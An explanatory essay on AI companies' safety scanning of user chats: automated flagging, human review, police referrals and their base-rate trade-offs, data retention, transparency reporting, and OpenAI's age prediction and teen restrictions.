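OpenAI uses software for the first stage of safety scanning, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Classifiers sort text into categories such as threats, reasoning models can consider a longer exchange, and hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When the software flags a conversation or account, trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If they find an imminent and credible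 risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

Staff have to read flagged chats because even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. Its software flags 90% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the others. That gives 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users is dangerous. Sending all these cases to the police would be absurd, but reviewing them means strangers read the private conversations of about 100,000 harmless people.

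OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI said referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports in support.

One case concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation.

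Police in Florida also received only one side in a case described by 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), in which a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he would rape and kill his former girlfriend. The case did not depend on the chats alone, because she had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August and received eight years' probation.

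There seems to be little reason to give investigators only the user's side of a conversation. If a chatbot has suggested a scene for a crime novel, "I'd do it before the end of the month" means something different from the same words typed into an empty chat. The chatbot's replies would also show whether it had discouraged the user or helped.

Anthropic also refers users to the police. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested a woman at home after the company flagged a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

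The opposite failure can be much worse. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that the company flagged the shooter's conversations but did not warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Without those chats, outsiders can't judge whether a reasonable reviewer would have called the police.

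OpenAI treats suicide differently. Under the policy it described in 2025, it did not automatically refer people who talked about harming themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy (CADE Project, *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*). Instead, ChatGPT directed them to crisis lines. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name someone for the company to contact if they seemed to need support. The feature can be opt-in because the adult who refuses it is also the person at risk.

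### What consumers and businesses can refuse

OpenAI's policies give consumers control over several uses of their chats, but no way to opt out of safety scanning.

| What OpenAI does | Can a ChatGPT consumer refuse? |
| --- | --- |
| Trains models on chats | Yes, in settings |
| Remembers details for later chats | Yes, in settings |
| Scans chats automatically for danger | No |
| Has staff read flagged chats | No |
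| Estimates the user's age | By verifying it, if the account is eligible |
| Alerts a parent about a teenager | Yes, by not linking the accounts |

A consumer can limit how long OpenAI keeps most chats by deleting them. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days but can keep some for longer for security or legal reasons. Under its 2025 privacy pages, Anthropic could keep a chat that its systems had flagged as breaking the rules for up to two years, and the chat's safety scores for up to seven. A chat flagged by mistake could therefore leave a record long after an ordinary deleted chat was gone.

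Some business customers can get much shorter retention. OpenAI's 2025 documentation said it kept API logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers could arrange "zero data retention", under which OpenAI kept no such logs. It could still check requests while processing them, and it kept any image it flagged as possible child sexual abuse for review. Anthropic offered similar agreements. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise could also set how long OpenAI kept their organisation's chats.

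In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. The order lasted until late September and didn't cover Enterprise or Edu workspaces, or developers with zero-retention agreements. Consumers had no comparable protection, even for deleted chats about private matters such as an abortion.

The justification for treating businesses differently is that OpenAI knows who they are, has a contract with them and can hold them responsible for what their users do. This is reasonable for a hospital that supervises its own staff, but less so for an app that passes on unchecked messages from millions of strangers. Employees may not gain privacy either, since their employer may be able to read chats that OpenAI has agreed to delete.

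### Why an opt-out would defeat the scanning

The people most likely to refuse safety scanning would include those it is meant to catch. Suppose the service with 100 million users lets them turn scanning off, and 5% of the harmless users and 80% of those planning violence do so. The software now scans only 200 of the 1,000 dangerous users and flags 180 of them, down from 900. It still produces about 95,000 false alarms, so reviewers read almost as many harmless chats as before but find only a fifth as many dangerous people.

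The company couldn't solve this by investigating everyone who opted out. That group would contain 5 million harmless users and 800 dangerous ones, or about one dangerous user in 6,250. Most would have opted out because they disliked having a company read their chats, and the policy would punish them for that choice.

The 80% is a guess, and it may be too high for impulsive violence. The Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed his plans for two months, even though OpenAI had already disclosed in 2025 that it might report such users. People in a rage may not think to open the settings. Someone planning a cyberattack or trying to make a weapon is more likely to, and can also switch to a model running on their own computer, which no company monitors. Mandatory scanning therefore catches careless people better than careful ones. This limits its value, but it doesn't justify letting careful people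 turn it off.

### Safeguards in place of consent

If users can't refuse scanning, other rules have to limit it. The most important is a restriction on what the scanning can be used for. A company that reads chats to prevent violence should not also use what it finds to sell advertising or look for petty offences. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and holds them to confidentiality rules, but "potentially harmful content" is a broad category, and the company decides what it covers.

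Notice is currently weak. Many people learned about OpenAI's police referrals in August 2025 from the middle of a long post about mental health. Al-Sibai described this as a quiet announcement in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. OpenAI writes in *Transparency & content moderation* that it "may notify" users when it acts against them. It can't warn someone before the police arrive, but it could tell them once an investigation had closed without charges. American wiretap law works roughly like this, normally requiring notice within 90 days of the end of a wiretap, though a judge can postpone it.

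Users can appeal OpenAI's enforcement decisions, and OpenAI will reverse those it finds mistaken. An appeal can restore a banned account, but it does much less for someone whose neighbours have watched sheriff's deputies lead them away. The checks before a referral to police therefore need to be stricter than those before a ban.

Outsiders also need enough data to judge the system. OpenAI's reporting on government requests is a better model than its referral count. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy*, OpenAI discloses data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives the number of requests it received and the number it fulfilled. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data for 62 of 75 requests for chat content, but for only one of ten emergency requests. Total requests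 rose from 309 in that period to 794 in the first half of 2026, according to *Trust & transparency*.

The same page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in those six months. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, whereas OpenAI largely sets its own threshold for reporting threats of violence. An outside check is therefore more important for violence referrals, even though there are far fewer of them.

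OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or error rates. European law already requires some disclosure about content moderation, which OpenAI provides in its *Transparency Report 2025*. An independent auditor could learn more by reading a random sample of flagged chats, including those that reviewers dismissed. Only the dismissed chats would show how often the company misses a case like the one alleged in Tumbler Ridge.

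### When the system can't tell a user's age

Since January 2026 OpenAI has also used people's activity to estimate whether they are under 18. The system uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, the general topics they discuss and the age they gave. If it estimates that someone is under 18, OpenAI moves them to a restricted version, launched in August as ChatGPT for Teens, even if they gave an adult's date of birth.

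When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age or knows too little to estimate it, its default is to treat the user as a minor, as it explained in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). How many adults this affects depends on how confident the system has to be. If p is the probability that a user is a minor, treating them as one does less expected harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × A

where M is the harm of treating a minor as an adult and A is the harm of treating an adult as a minor. If the first mistake is nine times as bad, a 10% chance that the user is a minor is enough to justify the restrictions. OpenAI has published neither its threshold nor its error rates.

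Even a fairly accurate system can restrict many adults. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, 10 million of which belong to minors. If the system restricts 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults, it classifies 94.5% of accounts correctly. It also puts 4.5 million adults in the teen version, where they make up a third of the users, and leaves a million minors in the adult version.

An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a minor loses access to sexual and violent role play and some other sensitive content. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that from late 2026 these adults also lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless, which would inconvenience a locksmith, for example. But OpenAI doesn't show ads in accounts it believes belong to minors, so some adults may be happy to keep the restricted account.

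An adult placed in ChatGPT's restricted version can usually leave it by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes these within seven days and OpenAI never receives them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* argues that people mind the extra click less than having to give up more personal information because software misjudged them. Verifying also stops the predictions altogether, but not every account is eligible, and users who can't verify this way can email an objection. Until someone verifies, OpenAI keeps checking, so an adult may lose access to the full version after using it for a year. OpenAI emails people when it moves them.

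OpenAI acknowledges in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that asking for ID compromises adults' privacy, but considers the tradeoff worthwhile. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* accepts that safety and privacy can conflict but questions whether one must always come at the other's expense. Persona's short retention period is a small example of how a company can reduce the conflict.

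A minor mistaken for an adult misses the restrictions altogether, but correct placement doesn't guarantee safety. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk. If that is right, some of the adults in the teen version are being restricted for the sake of protection that teenagers there aren't getting.

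The restrictions come on automatically, but parental controls start only after a parent invites the teenager to link their accounts and the teenager accepts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off memory or model training, but can't read the conversations. If software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent. Since July 2026 it has also alerted linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

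An opt-in makes sense for these controls because some teenagers have good reason to keep a parent out, and an alert sent to an abusive father could make things worse. But the alerts then miss families who have never heard of them, and teenagers who get on badly with their parents are presumably among the least likely to accept an invitation. OpenAI could ask every teenager at sign-up to name an adult they trust, who needn't be a parent, or to say they would rather not.
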